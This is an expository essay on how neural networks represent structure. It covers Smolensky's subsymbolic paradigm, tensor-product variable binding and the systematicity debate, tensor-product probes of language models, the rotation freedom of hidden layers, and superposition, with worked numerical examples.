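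Smolensky thought that concept-level laws would remain approximately right in many nonlinear networks, because units usually still add their inputs before applying the nonlinear function, and learning generally changes only the weights in that sum. This would explain why psychologists had some success with models in which activation spreads between units for whole concepts. In the small example, though, how accurate the approximation is depends on the network's state. A researcher who tested the network only on inputs with plenty of A would find a perfect law for B and would not discover that it fails when A is absent.

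The coffee example adds a further difficulty, because the example with A and B assumes that each concept has one pattern. If the pattern for coffee in a cup differs from the pattern for coffee in a can, the coordinate system changes with the context, even in a network that computes only weighted sums.

### Implementation and the butler's pantry

Some critics accepted connectionist models only as a way to run symbolic programs on parallel hardware. Smolensky agreed that either kind of system can simulate the other, but denied that this settled the dispute. When a conventional computer simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activations and weights, not for concepts such as coffee or cups. He cared about whether the behaviour can be described exactly and completely in terms of concepts. If it could, he wrote, connectionist modelling would become mere implementation, which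 would be a defeat for the programme.

John McCarthy, a computer scientist and leading advocate of using logic in artificial intelligence, raised a different objection in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a commentary on Smolensky's article. He found a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to explore, but somewhat doubted that the connectionism of the day would model it. He asked what knowledge networks can hold after learning, and left aside how they learn it.

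McCarthy took his example from Smolensky, who had described a network that Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton built from people's descriptions of imagined rooms. It has 40 units for features such as having a ceiling or containing a toilet, but none for a kitchen or a bathroom. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, it infers that the room also contains a coffee cup but no fireplace. A typical bathroom is a pattern of features with higher harmony than similar patterns, such as that of a bathroom without a bathtub.

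All 40 features describe a single room. McCarthy pointed out that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and that one might recognise a closet as a small, windowless room adjoining only a bedroom. These descriptions relate one room to another, and he could see no way to add them to the network. One might have to build an entirely different network without reusing any of the old one. He said the network lacked "elaboration tolerance", meaning that one could not add this kind of knowledge by extending the existing network.

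Finer features don't solve this problem. The designers could add a unit for "lies between the kitchen and the dining room", but it would still describe one room and wouldn't identify which kitchen was involved. "Brown liquid touching porcelain" has the same weakness because it builds a relation between two particular things into one feature, so it doesn't help represent tea touching glass.

McCarthy thought the difficulty could be overcome. A robot that has to pick up a connecting rod needs a description of where the rod is and how it is turned, not just that a rod is present, and he thought it very likely that a subsymbolic system could provide this description. O'Reilly and Busby's later network learned to answer questions about how two objects were related. But its designers included those relations in the task from the start, so the network doesn't show that one could add relations to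 a finished network of the kind McCarthy criticised.

Smolensky had conceded in the article that it was far from clear whether connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level cognitive tasks. He argued that the coffee example answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that connectionist mental states lack parts, since one can divide the pattern for a cup with coffee into approximate patterns for the cup and the coffee. But this division doesn't record which part plays which role, as McCarthy's pantry requires. Smolensky (1990) proposed using tensor products to build such roles into a distributed pattern, and wrote that connectionism could escape the brittleness of symbolic systems only if it found a natural way to include the sources of those systems' power.

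## How a distributed pattern can hold variables

A representation of a sentence with a subject and an object must record which is which. If a network represents "John loves Mary" by adding together the patterns for John, loving and Mary, it ends up in the same state for "Mary loves John". An ordinary program avoids this with two variables, one for the agent (who loves) and one for the patient (who is loved). Tensor products give a distributed pattern the same two variables without reserving any unit for either.

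### The systematicity argument

Smolensky developed this method in reply to a challenge from Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, adds that people who can imagine a cup of black coffee can also imagine a black cup of coffee, and that anyone who can infer "P and Q" from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q".

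Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by supposing that people think in an inner language. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, says this commits them to the claim that some mental representations are simple and others have parts. On their view, the meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement, and it can't occur unless its parts occur too. A mind with symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule that allows the order noun, verb, noun, can therefore think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John.

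A network with one unit per thought offers no such explanation, because having a unit for "John loves Mary" doesn't guarantee having one for "Mary loves John". Its designer could include both, but would have to do so separately for every such pair. Lormand considers whether evolution could have supplied the units instead. An insect that can think only of warm food, cold food, warm water and cold water might have four innate units. He finds this explanation implausible for people, because they have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person.

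Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism could at best explain how the brain implements a system of symbols. They thought it made little difference to their argument whether a concept corresponded to one unit or to a pattern. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the argument would then rule out systematicity in every network, including one that implements a symbolic computer. Everyone agreed that a network can implement such a computer, and a network that does so is systematic. He traced the mistake to extending the argument from local codes, where each concept stays at one unit, to distributed codes, where a concept's pattern can change with its place in a structure. His objection shows that the argument is flawed, but refuting Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion requires a network that is systematic without implementing symbols.

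### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, divides a structure into roles and fillers. In "John loves Mary", John fills the agent role and Mary fills the patient role. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The network builds its pattern in two steps:

1. It multiplies every entry of a filler vector by every entry of the corresponding role vector. The resulting grid of products, written f ⊗ r, is their tensor product, and it represents one binding, such as John as agent.
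2. It adds the grids for all the bindings in the structure.

pattern = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

For example, let John be (1, 0) and Mary be (0, 1). Let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role be (0.6, 0.8). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. Each grid has two rows, one per filler entry, and two columns, one per role entry. Units 1 and 2 form the top row, and units 3 and 4 form the bottom row.

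| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mary as patient | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| John loves Mary (sum) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mary loves John | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The two sentences now have different patterns. Reading a role from a pattern means multiplying each row's entries by the corresponding entries of a reading vector and adding the results, which gives one number per row. The obvious reading vector for the agent is its own role vector, (1, 0). For "John loves Mary" it gives (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary. The intrusion of Mary occurs because the two role vectors overlap. Smolensky showed that when role vectors have equal length, as here, the intrusion equals the cosine of the angle between them.

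A different reading vector removes the intrusion. It has to give 1 when multiplied with the agent vector and 0 when multiplied with the patient vector, and (1, −0.75) does both:

agent: 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 1  
patient: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0

This is the agent's unbinding vector. Applied to "John loves Mary", it gives (1, 0), which is exactly the vector for John. Applied to "Mary loves John", it gives exactly the vector for Mary. The patient's unbinding vector is (0, 1.25). Each role is a variable in the ordinary sense because one fixed operation returns its value from either sentence.

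Units 2 and 4 in this example still depend only on the patient, because the agent vector's second entry is zero. The role vectors in the next table, (1, 1) for the agent and (1, −1) for the patient, mix the two roles more thoroughly.

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Half of units 1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mary loves John | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
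| John loves John | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary loves Mary | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

No single unit now identifies the agent in every sentence. Units 1 and 3 have the same activations for "John loves Mary" as for "Mary loves John", and units 2 and 4 are both zero when someone loves himself or herself. But half the sum of the activations of units 1 and 2 is 1 whenever John is the agent and 0 whenever Mary is. A researcher who knew the role vectors could therefore identify the agent without error, though recording from one unit at a time might lead them to conclude that the network had no variable for the agent.

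John contributes (1, 1, 0, 0) to the pattern when he is the agent and (1, −1, 0, 0) when he is the patient. The two vectors are at right angles. A tensor code thus gives a concept different patterns in different contexts, as in the coffee example, but here the difference follows the same rule for every filler.

Smolensky also showed that many earlier designs were special cases of his. If each role has its own unit, the grid becomes a set of separate pools, one for each role, each holding the pattern of whatever fills that role. The agent and patient groups of Hinton and colleagues work this way, as do the seven letter positions of NETtalk. With distributed role vectors, all the bindings can share all the units.

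The arithmetic is also the same as for Hebbian learning in the rose and steak network, with binding units in place of weights. Role vectors at right angles to each other can serve as their own reading vectors, apart from a difference in scale, for the same reason that the uncorrelated visual patterns in that network did not interfere.

### Too many roles and too many sentences

Exact unbinding requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. N role units therefore allow at most N independent roles. Suppose the network with role vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) also needs a witness role, whose vector is halfway between those two, at (0.8, 0.4). Any reading vector that gives 1 for the agent and 0 for the patient must give ½ for the witness, so reading the agent returns the agent plus half of the witness. A later stage might still identify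 the agent by choosing the closest match from a list of known people, but it would be using outside knowledge to correct the reading.

Smolensky estimated how quickly such errors build up when the role vectors have length 1 and random directions in N dimensions, and each serves as its own reading vector. The average size of one intrusion is

√(2 / (π(N − 1)))

For N = 100 this is about 0.08, and the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler at about 13 bindings. He considered the estimate very conservative because it ignores that positive and negative intrusions partly cancel. By contrast, a network with a separate pool for each role stores every binding exactly until the pools are full, and then has to leave some out.

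Independent role vectors don't help if the network adds two sentences together. The sum of "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sue" is

(John + Bill) ⊗ agent + (Mary + Sue) ⊗ patient

which is also the sum of "John loves Sue" and "Bill loves Mary". This is the problem of the two dots again, with people in place of coordinates. Smolensky pointed out that a different choice of roles can avoid it. For pairs of letters, one can bind *a* to the role "followed by *b*" instead of "first letter", and then *ab* and *cd* together no longer look like *ad* and *cb*.

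The network can represent nested sentences, but this requires many more units. In "Bill knows that John loves Mary", the sentence "John loves Mary" fills a role, so the network multiplies that sentence's grid by another role vector. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, a simple sentence needs 1,000 binding units and one level of nesting needs 10,000.

### Whether recoverable parts do any work

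Fodor and McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990) that tensor products did not meet the challenge. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", which a process can find and act on, but the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1) has no such part. One can calculate that John is the agent, but in their view this doesn't make John's vector a cause of anything the network does next. They held that a process can respond to structure only if the parts are actually present.

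They also objected that a vector has no unique set of components. The pattern (1, 1, 1, −1) is the sum of John as agent and Mary as patient, but it is also the sum of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), neither of which represents one person in one role.

One answer is that a network can contain the unbinding operation. If a unit in the next layer has weights of ½ from units 1 and 2, its activation depends only on whether John is the agent. The variable then affects the processing even though no single unit in the layer below represents it. Chalmers accepted this answer but found it uninteresting. He thought that a network that always has to extract the parts before using them is essentially a symbol system built from units.

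He therefore trained a network to transform sentences without a separate step for taking them apart. The encoder was a recursive auto-associative memory, a network Jordan Pollack devised that compresses several patterns into one and learns to reconstruct them. It encoded 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive versions, each as a pattern over 13 units. Another network, with 13 hidden units, learned from 75 pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive version. On the other 50 active sentences, its output always decoded to the correct passive sentence, and it did equally well in the other direction.

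Chalmers regarded this as a direct counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin, and the perfect score on new pairs does rule out a memorised list. But the encoder had trained on all 250 sentences, so only the transformation was new. We also can't tell from the score what the hidden units of the transformation network did. They might have separated the agent from the patient and then recombined them, which would be much like the extraction he wanted to avoid.

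Fodor and McLaughlin also wanted an explanation of why thought has to be systematic, not just how a network could be. One can wire a network so that it can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can also represent "Mary loves John", but one could equally wire it to pair "John loves Mary" with some unrelated thought. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He thought the relevant question was whether a system would still become systematic if it developed under different conditions. He admitted that connectionists had no account of development that could show this.

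Guarini answered that "connectionist architecture" is too broad a term for much to follow from it. A network built to form tensor products is systematic by design, since it can combine any available filler with any available role. He also thought the lack of a unique decomposition was no special problem, because a symbolic system also needs a mechanism to divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill".

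Guarini and Lormand both defended tensor products as an explanation of systematicity but disagreed about what kind of explanation they provide. Guarini argued that the network does not implement a symbol system because its patterns have no literal parts. Lormand argued that the patterns do have syntactic structure, which would make them a new kind of language of thought. Nobody disputed the mathematics, so much of the disagreement was about what counts as a part.

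*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reported no known case of a major supporter of the symbolic view conceding in print that connectionists had a non-symbolic explanation. Smolensky later proposed that activation vectors encode symbolic trees whose structure explains the facts "acausally". In *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, Fodor (1997) compared this proposal to offering a free lunch.

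An experiment can settle part of the dispute. If "John as agent" is a real component of the pattern, subtracting it and adding "Mary as agent" should make the rest of the network behave as if Mary had been the agent in the sentence. Most other ways of splitting the vector would fail this test. The experiment requires a network that nobody designed to use tensor products, because a network designed that way would be expected to pass.

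### Tensor codes in trained networks

Smolensky expected some connectionists to say that a network with the right learning rule would learn to represent sentences on its own. He replied that someone would still have to explain how the learned representation worked, and that just observing trained networks had not been enough even for much simpler tasks. His formula later became a tool for such explanations.

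*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) examined recurrent networks that had learned to compress a sequence into one vector and then reproduce the sequence. Tensor-product representations closely approximated these vectors. The paper's conclusions about networks trained to represent sentences were more tentative, including that the training tasks then in use might not be enough to produce robust structure.

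McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extended the method to large language models. It has four steps:

1. Record the trained network's vector E for each of many inputs.
2. Describe each input as a set of fillers and roles, such as a word and its grammatical position.
3. Fit a vector for each filler and each role, together with a matrix W and a vector b, so that W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b is as close as possible to E.
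4. Put the fitted vector into the network in place of E and check whether the output stays the same.

The matrix W is necessary because nothing in training makes the grid line up with individual units. A network could stretch and rotate the grid without losing information, and each unit would then look meaningless on its own.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, report results for small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 20. The fitted vectors captured about 94% of the variance in the networks' own vectors. When the fitted vectors replaced the networks' own, the output was correct 99.97% of the time, so the 6% of variance they missed hardly affected the task.

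Zhang and McCoy also tested sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For embedding models, which are trained to turn a text into a single vector, the formula captured over 90% of the variance. For three language models, it captured over 60% of the variance in the activations at the final full stop. They suggest that this figure may be lower because training doesn't specifically require a language model to represent the sentence there. We can't tell from the percentage alone whether the remaining variance matters to the output.

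The same formula explains why arithmetic with vectors works. If the symbol in second position changes from 1 to 5, the pattern changes by W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂), whatever the other positions contain. The difference between the vectors for one pair of sequences can therefore be added to the vector for another sequence to make the same change. In the recurrent networks, the vector nearest to the result was the correct one 99.2% of the time. Zhang and McCoy did not exclude the input sequences from the candidates, so their test was stricter than the one that gave "queen". They also showed that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a layer's activations, can be understood as unbinding a role.

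A close fit shows that the contributions of the pairs add up, but not that the network builds each pair from separate codes for its filler and role. If the fitted filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, W can assign an unrelated vector to every pair, and twenty symbols in six positions make only 120 pairs. A network that treated "7 in third place" and "7 in fourth place" as two unrelated items would then fit the formula equally well, even with no common code for 7.

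McCoy and colleagues tested whether different pairings of word and role share the same pieces by trying their formula on new pairings. They fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject. It would not have worked if each pairing had its own arbitrary code. The result shows that the model's code is systematic, but not that the model could learn a word in one role and then use it in another, because a large language model's training text almost certainly includes many sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

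*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for shared components in a network's representations of the board game Othello. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, occupied by the current player or occupied by the opponent, which makes 192 combinations of square and state. An ordinary probe would learn a separate direction for each combination. The tensor-product probe instead learns one vector per square, one vector per state, and a map from the network's activations to a grid of bindings between them. Unbinding a square from this grid recovers its state.

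The editing results are the most directly relevant to Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. McCoy and colleagues took the network's vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and changed the role of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In these cases, a component affects the network's behavior in a specific and predictable way, even though no unit needs to carry it.

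The wider set of networks only partly helps with the question of necessity. McCoy and colleagues found tensor-like codes in three classes of small network and in seven language models, none of them designed to have such codes. Ordinary training thus led to similar codes in quite different networks, which begins to supply the account of development that Chalmers lacked. But the small networks had to manipulate lists, and language models have to predict text in which word order matters. The doubts in 2018 about sentence training suggest that the outcome depends on the task. It may also vary within a model. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests whether a language model's "verbalizable workspace", the representations it can put into words, contains bindings between roles and fillers.

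Fodor and Pylyshyn could claim these findings as support, because they had always accepted that a network might succeed by implementing symbols. McCoy and colleagues describe their findings as implicit symbolic structure. But on Guarini's definition, a network implements a symbol system only if the symbolic description is a complete and precise account of how the system behaves. The fitted formula replaces the part of the network that produces the representation, but it doesn't describe how the network's later layers turn that representation into an output.

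The researcher also has to propose the roles, and a good fit doesn't always show that they are the right ones. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences the subject is always the second word, so the formula would fit just as well if the model's variable were "second word" instead of "subject". Only sentences with the subject in another position, such as "tomorrow the actor will see the chef", could distinguish the two.

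## Why the training objective does not assign one variable to each unit

McCoy and colleagues needed a matrix to convert between their formula and a network's units because nothing in training makes the units match the formula. A training objective is the number that gradient descent reduces, usually the output error, sometimes plus a penalty on the weights. Two networks with the same outputs and the same penalty therefore score equally well, even if every unit in one corresponds to a variable and no unit in the other does.

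### Rotating a hidden layer

The argument is simplest for a linear hidden layer, in which each activation is a weighted sum of the inputs. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights into the layer and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it, so that the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix R, and replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹. The output becomes

W₂R⁻¹RW₁x = W₂W₁x

The two changes cancel for every input, including inputs that never occurred in training.

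For example, suppose a network predicts a crop's growth from temperature t and rainfall r. One hidden unit equals t, the other equals r, and the output is 3t + r. Rotating the layer by 45° gives two new units:

u₁ = (t + r)/√2  
u₂ = (r − t)/√2

The output weights change from 3 and 1 to 4/√2 and −2/√2.

| Temperature and rainfall | Original units | Rotated units | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
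| 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2.12, −0.71 | 7 |
| 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1.41, −1.41 | 6 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 |

Each rotated unit changes whenever either variable changes, so neither unit represents temperature alone. The layer still represents temperature as the combination (u₁ − u₂)/√2, which is a feature direction rather than a single unit.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the same point about word vectors and about a transformer's residual stream, the running total of activations to which each layer adds its results. They say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture distinguishes its units from other directions, and that it only makes sense to ask whether a single unit is interpretable if the layer has such a basis.

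### What nonlinear units change

An activation function applied to each unit separately creates a privileged basis. A common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces a negative total with zero. This does not affect the original units in the crop network, because t and r are never negative. In the rotated network, it sets the second unit to zero whenever the temperature exceeds the rainfall. A temperature of 2 with no rain then gives the same activations, 1.41 and 0, as a temperature of 1 with rainfall of 1. The rotated network therefore predicts growth of 4 in both cases, although the correct values are 6 and 4. Because the rotation now increases the error, gradient descent can distinguish the two versions.

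For most sets of weights, a ReLU layer allows only two kinds of change that leave the output exactly the same, and neither mixes variables. One can swap units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

But the nonlinearity does not force the variables onto separate units. Suppose the second rotated unit has a bias of +10. Its total stays positive unless the temperature exceeds the rainfall by more than about 14. Within that range the ReLU changes nothing, and the output unit's bias can cancel the extra 10, so the rotated network works perfectly again. When Elhage and colleagues gave one of their ReLU hidden layers a bias, training made all the biases positive, and the units behaved linearly.

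A nonlinearity can also favour units that do not correspond to anything a person would look for. In the symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues, for example, the solution depends on the nonlinearity, but neither hidden unit represents symmetry.

### The effect of weight decay

Some training objectives also penalise large weights. Weight decay, which Hinton used in the family-tree network, is equivalent to adding a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error. It can split one job between two units, each with weights half as large as a single unit would need, because, as Hinton noted,

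(w/2)² + (w/2)² < w²

A single connection with a weight of 3 has a penalty of 9, whereas two connections with weights of 1.5 have a total penalty of 4.5.

The inequality applies when two units already carry the same signal to a third. The third unit receives the same total however the two connections divide it, and the penalty is lowest when each supplies half. But the second unit's incoming weights add to the penalty. Let U be the sum of the squares of one unit's incoming weights and V the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. One unit has a penalty of U + V. Two copies with the same incoming weights and half the outgoing weights have a penalty of 2U + V/2, which is lower only if V is more than twice U. For example, if a unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, copying it reduces the penalty from 10 to 6.5. If the two weights are swapped, copying the unit raises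 the penalty from 10 to 18.5.

In a linear network, even this preference disappears once training has adjusted both layers. The strength of a path through one hidden unit is its incoming weight times its outgoing weight, and for a given strength, the penalty is lowest when the two weights are the same size. A path of strength 4 then has two weights of 2 and a penalty of 8. If it is split into two paths of strength 2, each through its own unit, each path has two weights of √2 and a penalty of 4, so the total is still 8. In general, a path of strength p has a minimum penalty of 2p, so dividing p among any number of units, equally or unequally, does not change the total.

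Weight decay doesn't prevent rotation either, because a rotation preserves the sum of squares. The squares of the crop network's output weights, 3 and 1, add up to 10, as do the squares of the rotated weights, 4/√2 and −2/√2. But the penalty rules out many other invertible matrices, such as those that make some weights huge and others tiny.

It has a different effect to penalise the sum of the hidden units' absolute activations, which Elhage and colleagues mention as another way to create a privileged basis. When the temperature is 2 and there is no rain, this sum is 2 in the original linear network and 2.83 in the rotated one. When temperature and rainfall are both 1, the sum is 2 in the original network and 1.41 in the rotated one. The penalty therefore favours one variable per unit if the variables seldom occur together, and units that mix the variables if they usually do.

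### The order in which a network learns distinctions

The data strongly influence which distinctions a network learns, and when, although the objective doesn't determine which units represent them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out this influence of the data exactly for deep linear networks, which have a hidden layer but no nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix of weights could, but the hidden layer changes how it learns, because the size of each step in one layer depends on the weights in the other. Their solution assumes small random starting weights, a low learning rate and nearly uncorrelated inputs.

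They used singular value decomposition, which divides the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate modes. Each mode links a pattern over the items with a pattern over their properties, and has a strength s, called its singular value. With a hidden layer, the time needed to learn a mode is approximately

t = (τ/s)·ln(s/ε)

where ε is the mode's small starting strength and τ sets the time scale. Without a hidden layer, the time is τ·ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s.

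Their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In the version used here, all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The table gives the modes for this version, with times in units of τ and ε = 0.001.

| Mode | Strength | Time with a hidden layer | Time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
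| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The network with a hidden layer learns the broad distinction well before the narrow ones. In between, it treats the canary and the salmon alike, so its estimate that a salmon can fly rises to 0.25 with the first mode and to 0.5 with the second. The estimate falls to zero when the network learns to distinguish the two animals. Saxe and colleagues report the same rise and fall, and compare it to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. In a network without a hidden layer, the error never grows in this way.

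The linear theory explains earlier simulations by Rogers and McClelland. Their 2007 précis of *Semantic Cognition* describes a network that Rumelhart designed, building on Hinton's work. It has one input unit per item and one per relation, and given "canary" and "can", it should turn on the outputs for growing, moving, flying and singing. Its hidden patterns first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. This order depends on broad categories having larger singular values in the data than narrow ones. It doesn't depend on the nonlinearity of Rumelhart's units, because the linear theory reproduces it.

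A weak pattern may not form at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f properties, hidden in a noisy data set of Nₒ items and N_f properties. The network learns the category only if

SNR · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1

Here SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, increases with how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, and the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71, and the network cannot distinguish it from noise, even though it might seem natural to a person.

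The theory leaves the hidden layer free to rotate, and networks that start with small weights should differ by little more than a rotation. In the simulations, networks that started with different small weights ended with different unit responses, but the similarities between their patterns for the items were nearly identical. Networks that started with large weights differed in these similarities as well, although they computed the same outputs. The small-weight result may explain why Sejnowski and Rosenberg found the same cluster tree in three versions of NETtalk whose units they could not match, though NETtalk is nonlinear and the theory doesn't strictly cover it.

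Rogers and McClelland hold that the learned units in Rumelhart's network do not correspond to any features, and that nobody can tell what the network has learned from their activations alone. Free rotation would explain this in a linear layer. The claim that units correspond to no features is too strong as a general rule for nonlinear layers, since Hinton's similar network had units for nationality and generation.

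### Five features in two dimensions

All these layers have room for every variable they need. Elhage and colleagues asked what happens when they don't, and gave what they believed was the first clear demonstration of superposition in a neural network, although other researchers had suggested the idea earlier. Their model compresses n features into m dimensions and tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

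Each entry of x is one feature, which is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed layer. The network multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's value and adds the results. To estimate a feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU. The objective is the squared error, with more weight on some features than others.

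When five features were active most of the time, a network trained to represent them in two dimensions placed the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

One can check by hand how a pentagon works. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. Let L be the squared length of each direction and b the bias. If a single feature has a value of 1, its own estimate should be 1 and its neighbours' estimates should be 0:

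L + b = 1  
L·cos 72° + b = 0

The solution is L = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The two features farther away have negative totals, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. The table shows the results for other inputs, with the features numbered in order around the pentagon.

| Active features | Estimates for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature 1 at 0.5 | 0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
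| Features 1 and 2 at 1 | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 at 1 | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, the network estimates each at 1.447 instead of 1. Two active features that are not neighbours cancel each other, and the network instead gives a positive estimate for the absent feature between them, like the ghosts in Rosenfeld and Touretzky's memories. These weights also underestimate a weakly active feature, as the second row shows, so they would not be the best choice for values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

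The code is useful only if features rarely occur together. If there are five features and each is active in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active in about 8% of inputs. If each is active in 50% of inputs, that figure rises to 81%.

### When sharing a dimension reduces the error

Without a ReLU, a network is linear, and its error has one part that falls as it represents more features and another that rises with interference, the effect of one feature on another's estimate. Elhage and colleagues show that, because of this interference, a linear network gains nothing by representing more features than it has dimensions. Adding a ReLU removes negative interference when a single feature is active, and a negative bias can also remove small amounts of positive interference.

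The smallest example has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can represent only the first, and always guess the average value of the second. Or it can give them opposite directions, so that the layer's activation is x₁ − x₂. A positive activation then indicates the first feature and a negative one the second. If each feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared errors are

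one feature left out: p/3 − p²/4  
opposite directions: p²/3

Opposite directions give the lower error when p is less than 4/7, or about 57%. Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement changes abruptly at such boundaries and also depends on how important the extra feature is.

Correlations between features affect how a network arranges them. In small networks, training put features that occur together at right angles where possible and side by side otherwise, and it pointed features that never occur together in opposite directions. The pentagon suggests a reason, since two active neighbours produce a total squared error of 0.4, while two active features that aren't neighbours produce 2.2.

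Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In Elhage and colleagues' model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, many features formed separate groups arranged as pairs, triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. They suspected that this regularity was at least partly peculiar to their model.

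### From shared dimensions to polysemantic units

The compressed layer in this model is linear, so the pentagon can be rotated to any angle. Superposition and free rotation are separate causes of unreadable units, and this layer has both. To study units with a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five units. At each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

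| How often each feature is active | Best code for the five units |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each unit represents one feature |
| About 20% to 50% | Three units represent one feature each, and two share three features |
| 15% | Two units represent one feature each, and three share five features |
| 12% | One unit represents one feature, and four share six features |
| 5% to 8% | All five units share eight features |
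| 4% or less | Each feature is a different pair of units |

Five units form exactly ten pairs, so the last code fits all ten features. The same architecture and objective produced both readable and polysemantic units, depending on the statistics of the data. The researchers selected the best of many runs, so the table shows which codes minimise the error, but an ordinary training run may not reach them.

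"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that networks can also compute with features in superposition, by training networks to calculate absolute values. In the paper's models, vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause an error, more than tripled as superposition formed. Interference can let small changes to several unrelated features add up to a large error in an important one.

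Superposition and the coarse coding of the 1980s both fail when too many items are present at once. But the overlap in coarse coding is useful, whereas neighbours on the pentagon need not have anything in common, and their overlap is purely a drawback of having too few dimensions. Coarse coding also doesn't require a shortage of dimensions, since the earlier example used 1,000 units for only two coordinates. So finding a unit that responds to many things is not enough to show that a layer is in superposition.

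*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews other proposed causes of polysemantic units. It credits Scherlis and colleagues with the view that a network makes the best use of limited capacity when less important features share units, which is close to the reasoning of Elhage and colleagues. Hänni and colleagues argued that superposition helps a network compute as well as save storage. Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic units can also arise incidentally, from noise or from a penalty that encourages sparse activity, even when the network has enough dimensions. Adding units should help if the cause is a shortage of dimensions, but not necessarily if it is an accident of training.

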